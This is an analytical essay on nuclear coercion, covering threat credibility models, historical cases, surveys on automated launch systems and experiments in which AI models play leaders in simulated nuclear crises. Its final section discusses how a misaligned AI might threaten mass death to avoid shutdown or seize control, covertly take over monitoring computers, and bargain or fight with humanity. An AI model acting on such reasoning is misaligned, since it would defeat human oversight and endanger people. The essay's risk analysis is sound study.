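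Coercers sometimes want to punish a target that has complied. During the *Mayaguez* crisis of 1975, Kissinger argued for air strikes on Cambodia even after the ship's crew was free, and recommended carrying them out "ferociously". He wanted to discourage other governments from taking hostages. But a government that learned of his advice might also conclude that releasing hostages would not protect it.

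Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that greater military power makes a state's threats easier to believe, because the state has a better chance of winning a war, but makes its assurances harder to believe, because it can easily come back with another demand. They do not predict which effect will be larger.

A March 2018 survey of 1,028 Americans tested this. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region. They also varied whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed Vietnam for more. When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less credible. A record of restraint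 made its assurances more credible. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demand when they believed both its threats and its assurances. But they were ordinary citizens, and China was threatening provocations against American forces, not a nuclear attack.

Cebul and his colleagues also cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen's work on Korea in 1950. When American forces crossed into North Korea that October, Mao decided that war with the United States was coming whatever he did, and he then dismissed American promises of restraint. *q* had risen almost to *p*, so stronger threats could not have kept China out of the war unless they also reduced *q*.

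As in the first section, a target that fears further demands also expects to lose more by complying, so *S* is larger. If it expects four more demands of the same size, it is deciding whether to give up 100 rather than 20. With *D* at 1,000 and *q* at zero, *p* would then have to exceed 10 percent instead of 2. The target could still refuse the later demands, but by then it might be weaker or have a reputation for giving in.

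Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that weak states resist strong ones partly to protect their reputation, since backing down would invite more threats. A strong state could offset this by asking for less or offering something in return, but strong states tend to underestimate how much the target cares about its reputation. Cebul and his colleagues prefer a simpler explanation. If the target expects more demands whatever it does, it gains nothing by giving in now, even if fighting would do nothing for its reputation.

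After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its unconventional weapons programs and admitted inspectors, though it never told them everything. Its leaders gradually concluded that compliance would never end the economic sanctions. According to Pauly, Saddam told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Because he expected sanctions whether or not he complied, their severity no longer gave him a reason to cooperate.

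The United States and Britain did better with Libya in 2003. Pauly finds that the invasion of Iraq and the capture of Saddam made their threats more credible, and that this led Muammar Gaddafi to ask for more assurance before giving up his nuclear program. The two governments kept potential opponents of a deal out of the talks and showed Gaddafi how much they already knew, so that he would not incriminate himself by confessing. Eight years after he gave up the program, British and American air power helped overthrow him. Other leaders may now find such assurances harder to believe.

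Pauly's cases involve sanctions and conventional force. With a nuclear threat, the taboo and political costs that lower the chance of attack if the target refuses (*p*) also lower the chance of attack if it complies (*q*), since attacking a government that had complied would be even harder to justify. The chance of nuclear attack after compliance therefore matters most when the target already thinks an attack is likely, as Chinese leaders did in the autumn of 1969. In other cases, a target has more reason to fear another demand than a nuclear attack.

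### How strength can lead to larger demands

A target may refuse a demand that is too large even when the threat is credible and the promise of restraint is sincere. *Coercion, Survival, and War* attributes some failures to demands that would endanger the target's survival if met. As the target's loss from conceding (*S*) approaches its loss from being attacked (*D*), it has little reason to give in unless attack is almost certain. If *S* exceeds *D*, even a certain attack isn't enough. For a leader who would lose office or be executed after giving in, *S* may exceed *D* much sooner than it would for the country.

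Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that military power itself tempts states to demand too much. In his model, the coercer chooses a demand without knowing how much the target will accept. A larger demand brings a larger gain if the target accepts it, but is more likely to lead to war.

Greater strength can lower a state's success rate by leading it to demand more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a demand worth 10 has a 90 percent chance of acceptance, a demand worth 50 has a 40 percent chance, and refusal leads to war. A fairly weak state that would lose 40 in the war gains 5 on average from the small demand and loses 4 on average from the large one, so it makes the small demand and usually gets it. A stronger state that would lose only 10 gains 8 on average from the small demand and 14 from the large one, so it makes the large demand, which is refused 60 percent of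 the time.

In 1939 Stalin wrongly assumed that Finland would not dare to fight the Soviet Union. He wanted a naval base on the Hanko peninsula, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border farther from Leningrad, and he conceded little when the Finns made counteroffers. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Coercion had failed, although the war was not a military defeat, since the Soviet Union ended up with more territory than it had first demanded.

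Sechser also concludes that coercion is more likely to succeed against a target that seems determined, because the coercer will demand less of it. A state that would have to use nuclear weapons if refused should likewise be cautious in its demands, because a refusal would be so damaging to it. The small Soviet demand on China in 1969 fits that reasoning, but the American demand on Japan does not.

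### Why a weaker nuclear state may be more believable

If credibility depends mainly on the stakes, a state with a few nuclear weapons may make more believable threats than one with thousands. Fanlo and Sukin argue that a vastly weaker nuclear state enters a crisis only when giving way would threaten its existence. If they are right, that state should accept a greater risk of nuclear war than its opponent will.

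The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023) varies the definition of a lopsided crisis, starting with an advantage of a single weapon and gradually raising the required ratio. It reports that the stronger side's advantage disappears once it has at least twice as many weapons. Where one side had at least eighteen times as many, the weaker side deterred the stronger one 82 percent of the time. At fifty times as many, the stronger side failed in every case except a disputed one involving France. Coding the outcomes differently produced similar results. But there have been few crises between nuclear-armed states, and only a small share of those were very lopsided.

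Kroenig expects the opposite, because the side with more weapons would suffer less in a nuclear war and so should be willing to run more risk. Downes and Glaser do not assume that a state with a small arsenal has a great deal at stake. A powerful state can also have large stakes in a dispute.

Fanlo and Sukin's main analysis leaves out monopolies, where the target cannot threaten nuclear retaliation, however determined it is. But even under a monopoly, the governments that resist are likely to be the ones for which *S* is large.

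### Threats that leave something to chance

So far, carrying out the threat has depended on a leader deciding to attack after a refusal. Schelling's theory of brinkmanship replaces that decision with the risk that a crisis could get out of control. A leader who would never order a nuclear attack over a small issue might still start or prolong such a crisis, which Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". Carrying out this threat does not have to be rational, because nobody has to decide to do it.

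A government can create such a risk in several ways. *Threading the Needle* describes placing conventional troops as a "tripwire", so that an attack on them obliges their government to react violently, and mixing nuclear weapons with conventional forces. In a confused battle, an officer might fire a nuclear weapon without permission, or a leader might order a strike because of a false report.

Brinkmanship can make a threat small enough to suit a small dispute. In the earlier example, the threatener would lose 500 and the target 1,000 if nuclear weapons were used, and the demand is worth 20 to each. Deliberately attacking after a refusal would make no sense. But a 3 percent chance of nuclear use gives the threatener an expected loss of 15, which is less than the 20 it hopes to gain. The target's expected loss is 30, so it should give in if complying would end the danger.

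Complying may not end the danger if the threatener has really lost some control of its forces. Pauly gives an example from 1757, when a French general agreed to let the British garrison of Fort William Henry leave in safety. His Native allies, whom the agreement deprived of their plunder, attacked the retreating column. Forces that might attack without orders make an attack more likely if the target defies the threat (*p*), but they may also make one more likely if it complies (*q*).

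The likelihood of accidental war is also unclear. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* argues that Schelling's strategy rests on a strong possibility of inadvertent war, and discusses the historian Marc Trachtenberg's doubts about that assumption. In an article on the psychology of brinkmanship, McDermott emphasizes that a leader must consciously choose to use nuclear weapons. Chance can still play a role, because the leader's emotions may lead to a decision that a cost-benefit calculation would not predict.

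The historical evidence for brinkmanship is mixed. The summary of *Standoffs* reports that nuclear-armed states do not manipulate risk in the way strategists of the 1960s expected. Ruiz and Preble found that in at least one crisis, nuclear use depended on one person's judgment, through a mechanism no head of state controlled. That supports Schelling's view that the danger can be real even when leaders want to avoid war, but that danger can influence a target only if the target knows about it.

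Brinkmanship is probably harder under a nuclear monopoly. When two nuclear-armed states confront each other, each may fear that the other is about to strike first, which can push both toward war. A target without nuclear weapons gives the threatener no such reason to fire in haste, though a nuclear-armed ally of the target might. If the target has no such ally, the threatener would have to create most of the danger itself, by visibly loosening control over its own weapons.

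## Experiments with automated launch systems and AI models in nuclear crises

The most extreme way for a government to loosen control over its nuclear weapons would be to let a machine decide when to fire them. No government has backed a demand with such a system, so Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, used surveys to test whether automation would make a nuclear threat more effective. Other researchers have put AI models in charge of nuclear-armed states in simulated crises.

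### How automation could make a threat believable

Automation could remove much of the threatener's chance to back down after a refusal. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An automated launch system could likewise serve as a commitment device, a way of binding oneself to a future action. It would fire when its sensors detected the forbidden act, regardless of the consequences, unless its makers had programmed it to take them into account.

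Other ways of raising the risk, such as putting forces on alert or letting junior officers decide, still leave a person who can refuse to fire. Automation reduces human choice but doesn't eliminate it, because leaders have to switch the system on and may be able to switch it off again. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, which was meant to guarantee retaliation rather than win concessions, was only partly automatic. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a bunker.

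### What the British public and MPs said

Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Everyone read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin first warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, saying only that Russia could detect such an attack. Respondents then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of an attack. About half of the public read that the launch would follow ordinary procedures, and the rest read that an AI system would launch automatically. The MPs read both versions of this threat.

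When the nuclear threat was stated openly in the first survey, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. This suggests that American presidents weakened their threats by keeping them vague.

Automation strengthened the threat further. Respondents in the first survey put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when a machine would decide than when Putin would. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing the line in the automated case, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin would decide. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically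 significant.

The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether or not the system was automated, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with. The MPs may also have thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down.

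An automated launch system that misreads its radar endangers everyone, including an opponent that has backed down, whereas a driver without a steering wheel is no danger to someone who has already left the road. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by more than 13 points, even if NATO held back. In the last section's terms, *p* and *q* rose by about the same amount, so automation gave respondents almost no extra reason to comply. They still became more willing to comply, perhaps because they reacted to the overall danger rather than to how much complying would reduce it.

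The results may not carry over to a nuclear monopoly, because Britain has nuclear weapons. Automation would not remove the political consequences of attacking a non-nuclear target, so leaders would have to accept those consequences when they switched the system on. The imaginary threat was also suited to automation, because radar can detect an aircraft. To enforce a demand for territory, the system would have to judge how much compliance was enough, and by when.

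Leaders may also be unwilling to give up the decision to launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points to an American law that calls for keeping a human in the loop, and to a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. The essay argues that the two leaders gave up nothing they wanted, since no political leader would hand over that decision.

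### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed states. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. One state had more nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army. On each turn, both models wrote an assessment, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline, and nine could run for up to 40 turns.

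Opponents seldom de-escalated in response to nuclear pressure. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including alerts and threats, and found that opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of them. They de-escalated after 18 percent of actions at or above the threshold of tactical nuclear use, and after 27 percent of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that".

De-escalation meant only that the opponent became less aggressive. Eight of the thirty options were concessions or withdrawals, starting with symbolic gestures of restraint, and no model ever chose one. The most accommodating action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Payne's percentages therefore can't be compared with the success rates of real demands, which measure how often the target did what the challenger asked.

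The rules help explain why the models never conceded. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. Depending on the scenario, the instructions also included a warning that backing down would drive away allies or that defeat would destroy the government. Surrendering and fighting on to defeat both counted as losing the game, and no real lives were at stake in either case.

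### An arsenal that opponents did not fear

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, even though Payne calculates that it had 57 percent of the two sides' nuclear power. It usually announced restraint and then followed through. Its opponents described it as a bluffer in their written assessments and kept escalating. The damage it could do (*D*) was large, but its opponents put the chance that it would attack (*p*) very low.

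In the games with deadlines, GPT-5.2 had the same forces but won six of eight, and it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in every one. In one game it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then ordered a series of nuclear strikes on the nineteenth. Gemini had just forecast that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold.

Payne concludes that a nuclear advantage is worth nothing if opponents think its owner won't use it. China's change of mind in August 1969 also supports this. But the games are a weak test of the idea. An advantage of 57 to 43 is small, and the scoring rewarded escalation, so a restrained player would probably have lost with any arsenal. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate.

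### How others reported and criticized the results

*Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, the announcement from Payne's university, King's College London, said that 95 percent of games saw tactical nuclear use and 76 percent reached strategic nuclear threats. Some commentators misread the first figure, which is the share of games in which tactical nuclear use happened at least once. AI Frontiers wrote that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or higher in at most 11 percent of its actions. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) wrongly gave 25 percent as the rate of de-escalation after an enemy used nuclear weapons.

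The LessWrong essay mainly objects to how the game handled accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a more violent one, never a milder one. It made 46 such replacements. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, and in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less violent action. Payne reports this, but also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go to the top of the scale.

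Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, praise the care Payne took but object to treating games between AI models as wargames, whose purpose is to study human judgment. In their view, such games can show only how the models behave. They are not surprised that the models escalated, because writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. When the models' behavior fits Schelling's theory, it does little to confirm the theory, because the models probably learned from his books.

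### Two studies of how models choose

In August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues) tested a wider range of decisions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. Eight AI models recommended an action from a fixed list, answering each version of each question five times, for about 380,000 responses.

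In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of responses, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of responses. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. When added sentences said the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, the rate rose significantly for three models, by up to 8.3 percentage points. The answers were also unstable, since all five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts.

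The number of decisions per game partly explains the gap between these low rates of nuclear use and Payne's 95 percent. An average game in his study involved about 31 decisions. If each had carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would have included it at least once. The rest of the gap is probably due to Payne's rules and the fact that his models were responding to an opponent.

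In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine AI models advise Alpha, the only state with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Launching the weapons would win at once with no possibility of retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics, and said that Alpha's leaders expected to win. Touchent wrote the prompt in English and also tested Japanese, French and Portuguese translations, running each version 30 times.

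The table shows how often two of the models launched.

| Model | Alpha's position | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Losing | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tied | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Winning | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Winning | 53% | 13% |

The language a model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. When Touchent gave Sonnet the English prompt for the winning position, it launched 40 percent of the time with no instruction about which language to reason in, 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese, and 93 percent when told to reason in English. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

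A state with a real nuclear monopoly would face political consequences for using its weapons, but Touchent's game imposed none, so only a model's own tendency to avoid nuclear use could prevent a launch. In English-language runs, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when Alpha was tied or winning, but launched 90 percent of the time when Alpha was losing. This does not show whether a threat would have worked, because the opponent's moves were fixed in advance and it could not give in.

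GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its behavior varied widely with the setup. It chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions. In Payne's games, it crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Given Touchent's English prompts, it launched every time, even when Alpha was already winning. Developers have released newer models since these studies, and those may behave differently.

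### The missing test

None of these experiments had an AI make a one-sided threat against people. Schwartz and Horowitz asked people about a threat from a human government. Payne's targets were other nuclear-armed AI models. Jensen and colleagues' questions ended when the model made its choice, so no target could respond.

NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) comes closest to testing whether AI can coerce people with one-sided nuclear threats. In its Arctic wargame, people playing NATO members faced a Russian team operated by AI, and the report found that AI could sustain pressure on human decision-makers. But the players represented an alliance that could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, and they had nothing at stake outside the game.

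## What the record implies for an AI that holds such weapons

No AI has threatened a government with mass death, so the only real evidence comes from states that threatened other states. If a misaligned AI gained the ability to kill a large part of humanity, people could not retaliate in kind. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* points out that biological and chemical weapons may do nothing to an AI system. But people could destroy the data centers, power supplies and chips that the AI runs on. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1948, when it had no atomic bomb but could send its army into Western Europe.

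### Shulman's exchange with Patel

In his 2023 conversation with Patel, Carl Shulman asked whether governments would still destroy the server farms of a misbehaving AI once it had shown it could kill most of their citizens. He thought they would hesitate, because they would be dealing with something more like a nuclear power than a criminal or a bad employee.

Patel objected that the AI would make such a threat only because it wanted to take over. He thought governments would realize this and would rather lose most of their population than all their power. Shulman answered that refusing would mean certain and immediate death, while yielding would leave people alive with an uncertain future. They might catch up with the AI later, or it might keep a promise to treat them well.

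Shulman imagined the AI demanding that people leave it alone while it built robots and factories that could keep running without human help. He thought the threat could prevent many countermeasures and gain the AI a good deal of influence, but not control of the whole world.

By Sechser's rule this is deterrence, because people could comply by doing nothing. Each day that passed quietly would make the promise of safety more believable, but it would also leave the AI stronger and less dependent on people. On Avey's account, Stalin faced a milder version of this problem over Berlin, where waiting favored the West.

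### "Do not shut me down" and "hand over control"

Shulman and Patel disagree mainly about how much people would lose by complying. That loss is *S* in the compliance condition, (*p* − *q*) × *D* > *S*, where *p* and *q* are the chances of attack after refusal and after compliance.

The numbers below are invented. Mass death, *D*, counts as a loss of 1,000, and permanent loss of control to the AI as a loss of 900. Leaving the AI running counts as a loss of 20, plus 900 multiplied by the chance that it later takes over.

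| Demand | Chance of takeover after complying | *S* | *p* | *q* | (*p* − *q*) × *D* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not shut me down | 30% | 290 | 60% | 5% | 550 | Comply |
| Do not shut me down | 60% | 560 | 60% | 5% | 550 | Refuse |
| Do not shut me down | 30% | 290 | 60% | 40% | 200 | Refuse |
| Hand over control | 100% | 900 | 90% | 10% | 800 | Refuse |

In the first row, which is close to Shulman's view, people let the AI run because takeover is possible but far from certain. Patel thinks yielding would obviously lead to takeover, so people would refuse, as in the second row. In the third row, people refuse because they think the AI might well kill them anyway. A demand for control fails even when the threat is very credible, because people would lose almost as much by complying as by being attacked.

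These results depend heavily on the figure of 900. Someone who thought life under an AI would be only moderately bad might put the loss at 300, and would then hand over control in the case shown in the last row. Leaders may also have different interests from their countries. Shulman thinks an AI might find individual leaders and threaten to kill them that day unless they cooperated.

The table also treats humanity as one government, but several countries could destroy data centers. If one did and the AI responded by killing people everywhere, the countries that had complied would suffer too. Complying would therefore give a country little safety unless it could restrain the others, and this raises *q*.

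Shulman describes an AI that could avoid this problem by protecting those who surrendered while others visibly died. He thinks many people might then surrender themselves or their states. With *p* near 100 percent and *q* near zero, even the demand for control would succeed. The situation would resemble that of Japan in 1945, when the United States had already begun to carry out its threat and could stop when the Japanese gave in.

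### Which obstacles would still apply?

Nuclear-armed states usually cared less about the dispute than their targets did. An AI facing shutdown would be more like a state about to be conquered, so its threat to strike would be easier to believe. But Shulman notes that training constantly creates and destroys copies of AIs, so the goals that survive training probably put little weight on any one copy. Such an AI might accept the loss of one data center but kill to protect the last one. A threat to kill billions unless people gave it control would be less believable, because if they refused, the AI would still be running and have something to lose.

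The AI would also depend on its targets more than any nuclear-armed state has depended on its own. If it killed most people too early, it would lose the workers who run its power plants and make its chips. Shulman calls large server farms identifiable and vulnerable, especially early on. A very large AI would be hard to disperse. In his example, an 80-terabyte model would need hundreds of chips with 80 or 160 gigabytes of memory each, though the AI could probably fit many of its abilities into smaller models. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the AI policy researcher Delaney, also describes computing power as very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy.

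At this stage, carrying out the threat would be close to suicide for the AI. That makes both demands less credible, though people would also suffer if they attacked first, since Goldstein notes that some data centers may be inside cities. The AI might not always depend on people. Shulman says that a few isolated facilities able to rebuild industry from scratch would free it to use weapons of mass destruction, though he calls this a very extreme technological demand. An AI with such facilities could threaten an attack more credibly, but it would also have less reason to spare people who complied, because it would no longer need them.

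Fear of how other countries and voters would react held back Truman, Eisenhower and Nixon. An AI has no voters, and if it threatened everyone there would be no neutral countries to offend. It also might not share the moral belief behind the nuclear taboo. These differences make the AI more likely to attack those who refuse its demands, but they also remove a protection for those who comply.

An AI that needed human partners would have to be more careful, because a mass killing might frighten them into obedience but might also drive them to join its enemies. Shulman expects such an AI might offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind, in return for server farms and robots. He compares this with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which most of the soldiers who overthrew the Aztec empire were local allies whom the Spanish later subjugated.

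States with strong armies can often get what they want without nuclear weapons, which makes their nuclear threats harder to believe. An AI without an army or robots would have few other ways to stop people from switching it off, so its threat would be more credible. But a weapon of mass death cannot run a government or a power plant, so it would help the AI protect itself more than it would help it rule.

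An AI with better options might never make an open threat. In one of Shulman's scenarios, AIs secretly gain control of the computers meant to monitor them, while people go on building robots and military equipment that later stop obeying. An early threat would expose the AIs while people could still destroy the server farms. Shulman thinks some AIs might act early anyway because they fear being discovered or replaced by a newer model. Open threats might therefore come mostly from AIs in a weak position. Because of this selection effect, people would learn little about the hidden AIs from defeating the ones that made threats.

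Downes and Glaser's theory suggests that surprise would help an AI, but their few cases are weak evidence for the theory. Governments have also had years of public warnings about AI.

They might still not notice when the danger became real. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that in 1949 aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test, but some senior American officials still did not believe that their monopoly was over. The essay predicts that there will be no comparable way to detect superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field.

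An AI that took people by surprise would also have to prove that its weapon worked. The United States did this by destroying Hiroshima. If an AI killed many people as proof, governments would believe that it could attack again, but they would have little reason to trust its promises and might attack its data centers at once. Patel suggested a harmless but visible demonstration, which would show what the AI could do but not that it was willing to kill. Technical evidence might convince experts, but it could help them prepare a defense, a problem the United States did not have in August 1945.

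### Why people might believe the threat but not the promise

Several of these differences make an AI's threat to strike more believable than a president's. The AI may have more at stake and care less about world opinion. People may also expect a machine to follow through automatically. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make human governments' nuclear threats more effective. But a misaligned AI, unlike the launch systems in their surveys, would make the decision itself and could change its mind.

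People might also underestimate such an AI. Goldstein expects many people to keep seeing AIs as docile even after AIs can act on their own. Leaders who thought this way might be almost certain of winning and see no reason to bargain. If an AI had always behaved with restraint, opponents could assume it was bluffing, as GPT-5.2's opponents did in Payne's games.

Goldstein uses a standard model of war to explain why an AI and humanity might fight even though both would do better to make a deal. Suppose they are dividing resources worth 1, and a war would destroy 20 percent of them. If both sides think that each has a 50 percent chance of winning, each expects to get 0.4 from a war, so an even split is better for both. But if each side thinks its own chance is 80 percent, each expects 0.64. No deal can give both sides that much, because the two shares would add up to 1.28.

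He thinks such disagreements would be unusually likely. Scores on AI tests don't measure an AI's chance of winning a war, and AIs and people have never fought one. An AI may behave unpredictably in new situations and judge evidence differently from people. Both sides would also have reasons to exaggerate their strength, and their claims would be hard to check.

Even if the two sides agreed about their chances, they might not trust each other to keep a deal. An AI that sincerely promised to accept limits today might become much more powerful, break its promise and demand better terms next year. Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in ability, because they would leave people little time to respond. Delaney similarly argues that almost no earlier promise could bind a superpower with superintelligence once it was too strong for other countries to pressure.

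An AI's demand not to be shut down is therefore much larger than it sounds. Goldstein treats an off-switch as a form of power. People can always threaten the AI while they keep the switch, but if they give it up, they lose one of their main ways of enforcing any other agreement. He sees the same difficulty in bargaining over whether an AI may improve itself, because even a limited right to do so would make it somewhat stronger.

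A government that expects an opponent to grow stronger may attack while it still can. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for this reason. People might attack an AI before it grows stronger, and an AI that expected this might strike first. But states do not always act this way, and the United States did not attack the Soviet bomb project during the American nuclear monopoly.

Governments might be just as slow to attack data centers. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that states may be able to deter one another from seeking AI supremacy by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that this would delay AI development by at least six months. One problem is that no clear line separates an acceptable project from a dangerous one, so a country or a misaligned AI could advance in small steps, none of which seemed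 worth a war.

If fighting started, the two sides might find it hard to limit. States at war have sometimes stopped at a coastline or border, or refrained from using gas because the enemy could use it too. Goldstein, drawing on Schelling, argues that such limits work best when they mean the same thing to both sides. An AI may have no cities or civilians, in which case people could not offer to spare them in return for the AI sparing theirs.

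Goldstein illustrates this with a simple game. If both sides limit the war, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does better by limiting the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Without familiar stopping places, both sides may be less confident than that.

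One of Goldstein's suggestions is to create something like retaliation in kind. In 1955 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that countries publish "price lists" for acts of war. Goldstein imagines a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers. This would give an AI a clear reason to hold back if it valued the computers and could not easily replace them.

Goldstein's model covers AIs that are roughly as powerful as humanity. A far stronger AI might have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. We could learn little about such an AI from the record of nuclear threats, since everyone who made those threats had something to lose.

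### Bostrom on the American monopoly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used the American monopoly to argue that an AI might exploit an advantage that people would leave unused. According to a summary of his argument in the magazine Dialogue Review, the United States had a chance between 1945 and 1949 to become a "singleton", a power too dominant for anyone to challenge. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened the Soviet Union with a first strike, carrying out the threat if necessary. Or it could have used the monopoly to create a world government, and the magazine describes the Baruch plan as a step in that direction.

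Bostrom thinks three things that restrain people might not restrain an AI. Most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might. A human government has to worry that its supporters will turn against it, while an AI could act as a single unit. The third restraint is the enormous loss of lives, money and public support that a nuclear first strike would have caused.

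The history suggests that American leaders gave up less than this argument implies, because they had few bombs and their own planners doubted that an atomic attack would make the Soviet Union surrender or keep its army out of Western Europe. An AI in Truman's place would have had the same bombers and the same few bombs, however much risk it was willing to take. It might still have kept bombing as production increased, accepting losses in Europe that no American president would have, but nobody knows whether that would have worked.

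AIs also might not be united. Shulman discusses the possibility of several AI factions competing for power. If two factions fought, both would be worse off than any that stayed out, so they would have reasons for caution much like those of rival states.

### The power to disarm

The main reply to the nuclear record is that AI might make it possible to disarm an opponent, which the atomic bomb did not. The bomb could destroy a city, but it couldn't take away the Soviet army's ability to march west. *The Free World Must Prevail*, in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, claims that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligent AI could find an opponent's nuclear weapons and disable them with huge numbers of tiny drones.

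Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that a country that became the only one with nuclear weapons could "dictate terms to the rest of the world". It could demand tribute or annex territory. The record gives little support to the idea that such demands would work, as Byrnes found with Molotov in 1945. Annexation is different, because a country that can take land by force does not need its target to comply. If AI gave a country that ability, the poor record of nuclear threats would offer little reassurance.

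Goldstein and Salib doubt that disarming a nuclear power would be easy. Nuclear weapons use fairly simple technology, many are on submarines, and the weapons themselves are not on networks that an AI could hack. A country that feared losing its arsenal could let more people order a launch, or build a system that fired automatically. Those steps would make the country harder to disarm but increase the danger of an accidental war.

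In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that even a country with a large lead in AI could not dominate its rivals while they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. To remove that ability, it would have to destroy all their weapons, cut the communications needed to launch them, or shoot down almost every missile. A submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could be disastrous.

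The attacker could not test such a strike in advance. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Defenders would also have time to respond unless AI advanced very quickly, and some of their options are cheap. In the interview highlights that host Rodriguez published, Lalwani mentions decoys and netting over roads, and Winter-Levy suggests making missile trucks drive faster.

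Winter-Levy thinks that norms and politics would restrain a government even if it could disarm its rivals, as they helped restrain the United States during its monopoly. He adds that technological dominance did not defeat North Vietnam or the Taliban. Patel had put the same two cases to Shulman, who drew a different lesson. Shulman said that American forces could destroy almost any fixed target, but ethical, legal and reputational limits kept them from crushing local resistance. An AI might ignore those limits, and it could use cameras and phones to watch everyone in the territory it controlled.

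For a misaligned AI, the political part of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument is weak, but the technical part still applies. The AI would have to find the submarines too, and it could not rehearse the attack either. It might also have to disarm every nuclear-armed country at once, since any of them could attack its data centers.

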